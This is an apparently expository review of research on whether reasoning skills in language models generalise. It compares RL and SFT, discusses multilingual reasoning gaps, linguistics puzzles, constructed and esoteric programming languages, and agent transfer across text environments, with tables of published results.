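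The released models provide little evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) on one kind of problem helps with others. Those trained on subjects other than mathematics and code gained an average of 21.4 points on mathematics, but the two finance models among them got worse on most of the mathematics tests. The large gains came from Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues list its RL subject as instruction following, but RL on instruction following alone is unlikely to have produced such a gain.

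### Imitation compared with RL

A model can also learn mathematics through SFT, by imitating worked solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL by using each to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet been trained to answer users' questions, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they rewarded correct answers and supplied no solutions.

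They tested the results on three groups of four benchmarks. "Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medicine. "Non-reasoning" covers conversation, instruction following, detecting false statements and common-sense questions about time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
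|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on short solutions | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL and SFT on long reasoning produced similar gains in mathematics, but RL raised the average score on non-reasoning tasks (a transfer ratio of 0.29), while SFT cut it by more than half (a ratio of −1.11). Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 released reasoning models, although those also differed in their data and starting models.

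Answer format again accounts for part of these results. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning benchmark and all three trained versions scored between 65% and 70%, but they are unlikely to have learned that much about planning from mathematics. Without that benchmark, the "other reasoning" average is 36.6% before training, 37.5% after SFT on long reasoning and 46.2% after RL, so SFT added almost nothing. SFT also cut accuracy at detecting false statements from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing would score higher on yes-or-no questions, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

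Format may also explain why Huan and colleagues found much broader benefits from mathematics RL than Hu and colleagues did in *Breaking Barriers*. RL can teach a raw base model to work through a question and state an answer, which helps in every subject. Hu and colleagues' model had already learned this, so it had less to gain outside mathematics. It also had about a tenth as many parameters as Huan and colleagues' model, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters more.

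Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of a task instead of the subject. In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24, using each once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In a second task, the model followed street directions. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

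The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation. The table shows results under the new rules, as the percentage of games won or of navigation steps that were correct:

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
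| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The contrast comes more from the damage done by SFT than from the benefit of RL. After RL, the model still lost about 85% of the card games. The training examples all followed one rule, so a model could imitate them perfectly without reading the rule in the prompt. A model that keeps answering "north" when the only options are left and right will score close to zero.

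RL also depended on SFT in these experiments. Without the initial SFT, every attempt at RL on the text version of the card game failed, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful rewards. After too much SFT, RL could no longer restore performance under the new rule. Chu and colleagues also let the model revise its answer after feedback. Under the new card rule, RL improved accuracy by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.48 with one, so RL's advantage came partly from the chance to correct mistakes.

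### Why imitation may disturb other skills

SFT minimises a loss that depends on the probability $\pi$ that the model gives to each token $y_t$ of the example answer, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token that the model gives a 90% chance of coming next adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gives a 0.1% chance adds 6.9. Training therefore changes the model most where the example differs most from what the model would have written. Some of those differences matter for the mathematics, but others are only the teacher's habits, such as starting sentences with "Hmm" or "Wait".

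In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so training rarely reinforces a token that the model has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing. RL mostly shifts probability among outputs the model already tends to write, which should leave its behaviour on unrelated questions closer to what it was before training.

Huan and colleagues found evidence of this difference by measuring how far each trained model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.283 after SFT on short solutions and 0.019 after RL. They also asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The RL model's response had 14 such tokens, while the response from the model trained by SFT on long reasoning had 158, including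 many instances of "Wait". The second count is higher partly because a model that deliberates at length writes more tokens.

These measurements do not prove that the shift caused the lost skills. Another measure of the shift, based on the models' internal activity, was nearly equal on non-reasoning tasks for RL (36.9) and SFT on long reasoning (38.2), yet accuracy rose after RL and collapsed after SFT. A stronger test would vary the size of the shift under SFT while keeping the questions the same.

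### When imitation does transfer

The contrast between SFT and RL does not always hold. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with SFT on short chains of operations could carry out much longer ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, cites evidence that small models can reason better after imitating a strong model than after RL. It filters the SFT data to try to close the remaining generalisation gap.

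Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether SFT on abstract puzzles helps with realistic questions. They used three kinds of puzzle:

- Deduction: find truth values for variables that satisfy a logical formula.
- Induction: work out the next number in a sequence.
- Abduction: start from a goal and reason backwards to the facts that would make it true.

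Two larger teacher models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote up to five solutions to each puzzle. Cao and colleagues then trained two student models with about 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, to imitate these solutions. They trained separate versions on each kind of puzzle and on a mixture, using four ways of updating or enlarging the student. With two students and two teachers, this made 64 combinations.

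The tests of these models covered detective stories, everyday explanations, logic problems in ordinary language and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.60 points, but that is the best of many results. Accuracy improved in 50 of the 64 cases on αNLI, a test of choosing the most plausible explanation, in 41 on FOLIO, the logic test, and in only 18 on WinoWhy, which tests whether models can tell good reasons from bad ones.

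Training on deduction transferred best, but only by a small margin. The Qwen student's best average was 70.1% after deduction, 69.5% after induction, 69.3% after abduction and 69.0% after the mixture. Deduction training also helped more than abduction training on the detective stories, which mainly require abduction.

It is less clear what the students learned. The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction test puzzles, and Cao and colleagues did not remove solutions with wrong answers, so many of its training solutions must have been wrong. Yet training on its deduction solutions gave both students their best average results on realistic tasks. The students may have learned to work carefully from stated premises, or to set out their reasoning in a more useful form, without learning much valid deduction. Comparing them with students trained on equally long but unrelated reasoning would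 help distinguish these explanations.

The students also did better on realistic tasks with a teacher from their own family. With deduction puzzles, the Llama student's best average was 58.7% with the Llama teacher and 54.8% with the Qwen teacher, even though the Qwen teacher solved 82% of the deduction test puzzles. This fits the explanation above, since a student has to change less when its teacher writes the way it does.

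### Does RL add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, since the model earns no reward on a problem where every attempt fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

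Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k can test this claim. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model has a 40% chance of solving each of the five easier ones and a 5% chance of solving each of the five harder ones. After RL, it solves the easier ones 90% of the time and the harder ones never. These are the expected shares of problems solved:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
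|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 53% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has doubled pass@1 but halved pass@100. This could happen because the model nearly always uses the approach that works on the easier problems and no longer tries the unusual approaches that occasionally solved the harder problems. If RL uses eight attempts per problem, a problem with a 5% success rate has no correct attempt about two-thirds of the time, so training does little to reinforce those unusual approaches.

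Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2025 study often called Limit-of-RLVR. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the study found that RL often raised pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it. The results from OMEGA are consistent with this, since RL rarely helped when a problem needed a method that training had not rewarded.

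There is also evidence that RL can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. In Zhang and colleagues' small models, RL raised pass@128 on long problems of a story type that had appeared in pretraining only rarely and only in simple problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard RL tends to stay within the base model's limits, but claims that a curriculum can help RL exceed them by giving the model some structure before it has to learn from rewards alone. On this view, the limit comes from how developers choose and present the problems as well as from RL itself.

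The two sides partly disagree about what should count as an existing ability. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, it will fail in all 128 attempts almost 99% of the time. If RL raises that chance to 50%, pass@128 will show a new ability, although the model could in principle have produced the solution before. A high pass@k can also overstate what the base model could do when software marks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would get about 23% of them right at least once in 256 attempts.

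pass@1 matters more to someone who needs a dependable answer to a single question. pass@k matters more in mathematical research, where a system can try many times and software can check each proof. The recent solutions to open problems do not settle whether RL created the ability to find them, because nobody has published how often the same systems would succeed without RL, given thousands of attempts.

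## Does reasoning work in languages that are rare or absent in training?

The RL experiments above changed the subject of the problems but seldom their language. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that most open datasets for teaching models to reason are entirely in English. If a customer writes to the shopping agent in Swahili, the agent may misread the order, or read it correctly and then reason badly about it. Better translation would fix only the misreading, so it matters which problem causes the errors.

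### Misunderstood questions

Given a problem in Swahili, an open reasoning model typically restates it in English, reasons in English and writes the final answer in Swahili. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, measured how much goes wrong at each stage. On one Swahili problem, their main model, Qwen3-4B, wrote in its chain of thought that the question was confusing and then ignored a condition about a bad orange.

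The researchers put a correct English translation of the question at the start of the chain of thought to remove errors of understanding. They also took the answer from the chain of thought rather than the final response, which removed errors in writing the final answer. They attributed the remaining gap to reasoning.

The effects of the two corrections can overlap. Kang and colleagues therefore averaged the gain from the translation with and without the other correction:

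$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\right]$$

Here $S_0$ is accuracy with no correction, $S_U$ with the translation, $S_T$ with the answer taken from the chain of thought, and $S_{UT}$ with both. PolyMath is a multilingual mathematics benchmark. On its easiest level, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67 points. In Swahili, $S_U$ was 88.0%, $S_T$ was 31.7% and $S_{UT}$ was 90.1%. Understanding therefore accounts for about 59 points of the gap, writing the answer for about 2 and reasoning for about 6.

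The next table gives the percentage accuracy by language on the same 125 problems. In the last two columns, GPT-4.1 translated only the questions that a detector flagged.

| Language | No help | Correct translation supplied | Flagged questions translated | Share of questions translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 1.6 |
| Spanish | 93.9 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 3.7 |
| Korean | 90.7 | 93.1 | 91.5 | 5.9 |
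| Arabic | 89.6 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 4.8 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 3.7 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| Thai | 85.1 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 9.6 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 26.1 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 37.9 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Average | 81.1 | 91.9 | 88.0 | 19.3 |

Misunderstanding explains most of the gap in Swahili but only about a fifth of the much smaller gap in German. Even when given the correct English text, the model scored 5.6 points lower on the German problems than on the English ones. This difference amounts to only seven problems, and errors in the German version of the test could have caused some of it.

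The detector was a small network that used the model's internal state after reasoning to estimate whether the model had misunderstood the question. Translating only the flagged questions, about a fifth of the total, raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%. The detector flagged 86% of the Swahili questions, so most of them still needed translation. The method worked less well on a set of science questions, where it raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 3.8 points from translating every question.

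Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding are the main cause of the multilingual gap. Their easy-level results for gpt-oss-20b, a larger model, support this less strongly. Across the ten languages, its accuracy averaged 91% of its score in its best language, and giving it a correct translation raised that only to 94%. The study doesn't show how well a model reasons in Swahili, because the models reasoned mostly in English throughout.

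### Reasoning in English or in the question's language

When a model reasons in English about a question asked in another language, translation can lose part of the question, and a user who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) made open models reason in the question's language by instructing them to and by writing the first words of their chain of thought. The models usually scored higher when they reasoned in English. This advantage was larger for languages with less training text, and larger on GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) than on MGSM (school word problems in many languages).

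However, translation caused many of the errors that remained. On MGSM, it accounted for 77% of the model QwQ-32B's wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. Because these are shares of errors, they may represent few questions. If a model got 90 of 100 questions right, 77% of its errors would be about eight questions. Reasoning in the original language would improve overall accuracy only if it corrected more answers than it made wrong. The figures also depend on GPT-4o mini, a small language model used to classify the cause of each error. It only predicted whether reasoning in the original language would have avoided an error, and rerunning the question would be a better test.

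Saji and colleagues agree with Kang and colleagues that models often misread questions in low-resource languages. Kang and colleagues would give the model a better translation, whereas Saji and colleagues want developers to improve reasoning in the question's own language.

Forcing a model to reason in a language is a poor test of how well it could learn to reason in that language. When Mofakhami and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a phrase in the question's language, Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy on harder non-English PolyMath problems fell from 39.8% to 27.6%. The model had little or no practice reasoning this way, so the drop reflects both the language and the unfamiliar task.

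### Matched training in six languages

In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) gave models practice reasoning in languages other than English. They had a language model translate about 500,000 examples from Olmo 3's SFT data into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens each. Both copies were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one learned to reason in the same language and the other in English.

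The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. In the last column, the questions were in English, but the copy trained to reason in its own language still did so.

| Language | Own-language question, own-language reasoning | Own-language question, English reasoning | English question, own-language reasoning |
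|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 72.4 |

Reasoning in the question's language lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. An earlier study that used far less training data found a gap of about 19 points on AIME problems. In the matched comparison, the largest losses were still on AIME, at 5 to 7 points in four of the languages and 12 in Swahili.

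On the easy MGSM problems, by contrast, the Swahili model that reasoned in Swahili scored 93.2%, compared with 89.7% for the one that reasoned in English. This fits Saji and colleagues' account, because misreading is the main risk in an easy problem, while a hard one also demands strong reasoning. But Swahili was the only one of the five languages where this happened, and all the training data were translations. Any faults in the translated reasoning would mainly have harmed the models that learned from it, so Lasbordes and colleagues regard their estimate of the accuracy lost by not reasoning in English as an upper limit.

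The last two columns show that in French, German and Spanish, switching the reasoning to English helped more than switching the question to English, which goes against Kang and colleagues' view that understanding is the main problem. Switching the question helped more in Chinese and Swahili, so their explanation works best for the languages with the largest gaps. Part of the advantage of English questions may also come from the benchmarks themselves, several of which were machine translations. Lasbordes and colleagues used another model to find and rewrite malformed questions, but it may have missed some.

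Another comparison in the same study is better evidence for the importance of understanding. A model trained only on the English examples scored 38.0% on the Swahili tests, while one trained on Swahili questions and answers scored 70.5%. Both reasoned in English, so practice with Swahili text must have made most of the difference. The equivalent change for French added less than one percentage point.

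### Does reasoning transfer between languages?

Lasbordes and colleagues compared the six models trained to reason in their own languages, including English. Each model processes text through a stack of 36 layers. Training had changed the middle layers in similar ways across the models, but the outer layers in different ways. This suggested that the middle layers did much of the reasoning regardless of the language.

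They tested the idea by replacing ten middle layers of each non-English model with the same layers from the English model (eight for Chinese), without further training. The models still reasoned in their own languages. The swap closed 89% of the gap with English reasoning in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese, and the Spanish model slightly outperformed its English-reasoning counterpart. Layers from the German or Chinese model did not help the French one, so the benefit came from something the English model had learned better.

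The researchers chose which layers to swap based on French test scores, so the French result may be inflated. The Swahili model also remained about 9 points behind on AIME. The experiment still shows that a model can use reasoning learned in English to reason in another language.

Mofakhami and colleagues studied whether a model that has learned to reason in some languages will also reason in others. They tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, in languages for which it had no reasoning examples. When its examples covered English and one other language, it reasoned in the question's language on 14% of MGSM questions in the languages without examples. When they covered English and ten other languages, the share rose to 60%. On an instruction-following test, the same change raised the share only from 10% to 16%.

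Adding languages in this experiment made the model more likely to reason in the question's language but hardly changed its accuracy. Adding ordinary instructions and answers, without any reasoning, had a larger effect. When they made up 10% of the training mix, the share of MGSM reasoning in the question's language rose from 46% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. These languages were absent only from the reasoning examples, since both the pretraining data and the ordinary instructions included them.

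The final model learned to reason in 45 languages. On five of six non-English benchmarks, it scored at most about three points lower than a version trained to reason only in English. On the sixth, PolyMath, it scored 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for the English-reasoning version. This agrees with Lasbordes and colleagues' finding that reasoning in a language other than English lowers scores mainly on hard mathematics. Neither study used RL, and all the models in these experiments were much smaller than frontier models, for which the gaps may be quite different.

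### Puzzles about unfamiliar languages

Swahili is rare in training data, but not absent. Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, set puzzles in much rarer languages. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences with their translations, and contestants must work out the grammar and translate new ones. The puzzle should contain everything they need, so it tests reasoning rather than knowledge of the language.

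Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, tested OpenAI's o1 on LingOly, a collection of 90 puzzles from the United Kingdom's linguistics olympiad. The model outscored human contestants in 25 of 28 combinations of topic and difficulty. Its lead was smaller at the hardest level, where it scored 51% on syntax puzzles, against 47% for contestants, and fell behind on sound patterns, with 31% against 37%.

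o1 may have used knowledge of the languages instead of the puzzles' clues. Many of the 19 puzzles it solved completely involved well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. It did badly on Ngkolmpu, which has about a hundred speakers, and scored zero on a puzzle about Maonan, where the solver had to notice that different words applied to men and women. Contestants averaged 89% on a puzzle about Afrihili, a little-used constructed language, while o1 scored 48% and Claude 3 Opus 31%.

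The link with familiar languages is suggestive, but only four of the 19 fully solved puzzles came from the two hardest levels, so many of them may have been easy. The olympiad also publishes its puzzles and answers, so they may have been in the training data. In five matching puzzles, o1 listed the answers in alphabetical or numerical order. Majmudar and Filatova gave it no credit for these, even where some answers were right by chance.

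### Respelling the language

LingOly-TOO, a later benchmark, tries to separate knowledge from reasoning by changing the spelling of the language in each puzzle. The letters change according to a fixed key, but the relations between the words stay the same. Here is an invented example with four words:

| Meaning | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| I see | sumi | gera |
| you see | sumo | geru |
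| I hear | kati | pola |
| you hear | kato (to be found) | polu (to be found) |

The key replaces s with g, u with e, m with r, i with a, k with p, a with o, t with l and o with u. In the original, a solver compares the first two words and finds that the ending -i means "I" and -o means "you". Replacing -i with -o in *kati* gives *kato*. In the respelled version the endings are -a and -u, and the same method gives *polu*. Someone who already knew the language could write *kato* without looking at the other words, but that knowledge would not help them write *polu*.

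The key must preserve everything the solution depends on. If it turned both i and o into a, the words for "I see" and "you see" would become identical. If a rule applied only after vowels, the key would have to replace vowels with vowels. LingOly-TOO therefore uses a separate template for each puzzle to set out the permitted changes.

Models did better on average with the original spelling, which suggests that knowledge of the language accounted for some of their success. However, respelling could also make a puzzle harder by producing words that mean something else in English, or that a model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits into awkward pieces. Respelling a language that no model could know could test this. The original spelling would then give no advantage, so any fall in the score would come from the respelling itself.

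### Constructed languages

In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate between English and 21 invented languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. They turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the benchmark measures knowledge of words and grammar rather than reasoning.

Some of these languages borrow their vocabulary. The Interlingua for "All human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which an English or Spanish reader can partly guess. Kotava uses made-up words, and its version begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*. The benchmark scores a translation by how many short sequences of letters and words it shares with a reference translation.

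Ten open-weight models averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 from those with invented vocabulary. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Part of the advantage of borrowed vocabulary comes from the scoring, because an Interlingua sentence copied unchanged gets credit for the letter sequences it shares with its English translation. Supplying dictionary entries for the words in each sentence better tested whether vocabulary was the obstacle. The entries raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for translation into English by an average of 9.8 points for the invented vocabularies and 5.1 for the borrowed ones.

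Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages. These are some of its scores before and after training on about a million tokens:

| Language | Vocabulary | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingon | Invented | 9.7 → 55.4 | 7.9 → 56.5 |
| Quenya | Invented | 19.6 → 74.2 | 8.6 → 68.3 |
| Toki Pona | Borrowed, about 130 words | 23.2 → 41.1 | 13.3 → 59.6 |
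| Interlingua | Borrowed | 68.3 → 74.3 | 58.3 → 70.8 |
| Esperanto | Borrowed | 60.5 → 63.0 | 49.5 → 54.3 |

The model could translate almost no Klingon at first but learned to do so from examples, so its low initial score reflected a lack of training data rather than a general inability to handle such a language. Scores for the two invented vocabularies stayed low for roughly the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply.

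Toki Pona is difficult because of its ambiguity as well as its vocabulary. It has so few words that speakers have to describe a hovercraft as a "water-moving house". Qwen3.5-9B learned to build such descriptions, but still had difficulty turning them back into specific English words because many have more than one possible meaning.

The test and training sentences came from the same collections, which for Klingon and Quenya included translations of text from the game Minecraft. The gains are therefore in-distribution, and a model that translates these sentences well may still be unable to solve a problem posed in Klingon.

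### Ordinary programs in obscure languages

EsoLang-Bench tests whether models can solve problems in unfamiliar programming languages. It has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. An easy problem is adding two numbers, and a medium one is shifting every letter of a message along the alphabet. Harder problems include checking that brackets balance and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass all six tests for its problem to count as correct.

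Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The table shows how help beyond the language's documentation changed the share of problems that GPT-5.4 solved, in per cent, where each problem is worth 1.25 points:

| Help | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Shakespeare | Unlambda | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three example programs | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
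| Up to five attempts with error reports | 11.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The same, with a second model as critic | 10.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner, programmer and critic | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4's best result was in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in different directions across a grid, where it solved nine of the 20 easy problems. No model solved any problem above the easy level in any of the five languages, so the low overall scores reflect success on easy problems only.

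Sharma and Chopra report that the three example programs added an average of 0.8 percentage points across all models and languages, but their published scores imply a gain of about 0.3. They contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a compact language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model can use its knowledge of Python to understand Pyth examples, much as it can use Spanish or English to read Interlingua, but little of what it knows about other languages helps with Brainfuck.

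Feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code, appeared to help more. After each failed attempt, the model received the error message, or its program's output beside the correct output. But with eight independent attempts and no feedback, the model solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once, only two problems fewer than with five attempts and feedback. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having more attempts. Adding a critic, which could describe mistakes but not write code, did not improve the results.

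### Weak reasoning, unknown syntax or awkward tokens?

The best models' perfect scores in Python show that they could find suitable algorithms. Their errors in the esoteric languages suggest two obstacles. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's programs had invalid syntax when it was given only the documentation. More often, its programs ran but gave the wrong result, for example because they moved one memory cell too far. GPT-5.4 could use most of the syntax correctly but could not reliably implement an algorithm with such basic commands.

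Between 70% and 100% of the model's programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare failed before they could run. Some Shakespeare programs gave lines to characters who had not yet come on stage. The prompt included documentation explaining the rules, but the model did not follow them consistently. Programs that never run provide little evidence about the model's reasoning.

The form of a language must matter as well as its rarity. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference between the two groups to how scarce each language is in public code, but their counts don't support this very well. GitHub listed 125 repositories for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, yet the models solved nothing in Whitespace and did best in Befunge-98. Brainfuck had more than 20 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, but GPT-5.4's best score in Brainfuck was lower.

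Whitespace is the clearest case, because its only meaningful characters are spaces, tabs and line breaks. A tokeniser may combine several spaces into one token, so a model has to keep track of characters that it doesn't process one by one. Sharma and Chopra report that they ruled out both tokenisation and prompt wording as explanations for the zero scores. They found that many of the programs contained visible characters, which their interpreter rejected. Whitespace normally treats such characters as comments, so the strict interpreter may have caused some of the failures.

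Replacing the space, tab and line break in Whitespace with the letters S, T and L would test the effect of tokenisation directly. Every command would keep its meaning, but the characters would be easy for a model to handle. A large improvement would suggest that tokenisation had caused much of the difficulty, while continued failure would suggest a problem with the syntax or the reasoning.

Fine-tuning a model on a modest amount of Brainfuck, as Jeong and colleagues did with Klingon, would help show whether it fails because it lacks practice or because the language is difficult. If the trained model wrote valid programs but still solved only the easy problems, unfamiliar syntax could no longer explain its failures. Letting a model write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code would test something else, since the model would do most of the work in a familiar language.

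The published scores also stop at GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models that followed.

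## Do agents trained in some environments work in others?

In experiments on small open models, RL greatly improves an agent's performance in the environment where it trains. In other environments, RL helps the same agent in some experiments and harms it in others.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

The WebShop figures given earlier come from a study by Xi and colleagues that used five text environments: WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI. In TextCraft, the agent crafts items as in the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it fetches, heats or cleans objects in a simulated household. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and picks things up. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each trained model in all five.

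These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight attempts at each task, with the transfer ratio in the last column.

| Trained in | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft | SearchQA | ALFWorld | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 67.00 | 33.63 | 31.19 | 26.56 | |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 79.21 | 40.75 | 33.28 | 24.13 | 0.08 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 88.79 | 39.25 | 29.41 | 28.13 | −0.15 |
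| TextCraft | 38.30 | 77.95 | 80.88 | 32.19 | 31.50 | 0.14 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 80.33 | 35.25 | 46.12 | 16.75 | 0.40 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 72.91 | 36.13 | 29.59 | 92.00 | 0.05 |

The WebShop agent's average gain of 4.75 points elsewhere includes 12.21 on BabyAI and a loss of 2.43 on ALFWorld.

Much of the apparent transfer in the table comes from gains on BabyAI. Training in any of the other four environments raised the BabyAI score, by an average of 10.6 points, about half the gain from training in BabyAI itself. Across all 20 combinations of different training and test environments, the average gain was 3.44 points. Excluding tests on BabyAI, it was 1.65 points.

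Xi and colleagues suggest that agents transfer well to BabyAI and TextCraft because these need little background knowledge. BabyAI also lists the valid actions at each step and does not check their wording strictly, so an agent that has merely learned to respond in an orderly format could do better there. ALFWorld and SearchQA are strict and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens.", after every invalid action.

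Skills transferred far better between tasks in the same environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues called a task hard if the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did badly on it, and trained separate agents on the easy and the hard tasks. In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on hard tasks raised it to 81.4. Training on easy tasks thus gave 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The figure was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI, 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Training in the other four environments gave an average of only 7% of the improvement in WebShop that training in WebShop itself did.

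This suggests that much of what an agent learns from RL is how to operate one environment. The agent needs that knowledge for both easy and hard orders, but much of it is useless in a simulated kitchen.

### Why did training in BabyAI hurt the shopping agent?

The largest drop in the table is on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI giving the agent a list of valid actions. An agent trained with such a list can learn to pick from it without working out what the situation allows. WebShop provides no such list, so the agent has to decide from the page what to search for and click.

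The explanation is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter model's results don't fit it. Dependence on a list should have hurt both models in WebShop, yet the smaller model's score there rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50, whereas the larger model's rose slightly. Training an agent in BabyAI with the list removed would test the explanation directly.

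By contrast, training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.48 points. Both environments require the agent to search and then find the relevant information in long results. In one example, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box and chose a product from the wrong category, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for a few key details and found the right product. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.09 points, so a shared skill does not guarantee equal transfer in both directions. SearchQA also leaves less room for improvement, since even training in SearchQA itself raised the score by comparatively little.

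### Training in several environments

An agent trained in one environment and then another may forget how to work in the first. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments and found little forgetting. The score in the first environment fell by 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.25 points, in TextCraft after further training in SearchQA.

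In their published results, models trained in one environment and then a second usually scored lower in the second than models trained only there. This happened in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference over all pairs was 2.3 points. The most striking case was BabyAI, where the model scored 75.59 after training in ALFWorld first, compared with 88.79 after training in BabyAI alone. These results contradict their claim that a model trained in both environments generally matches or exceeds direct training in the second. Training elsewhere first therefore gave the agent no lasting advantage, although it may have learned faster at first.

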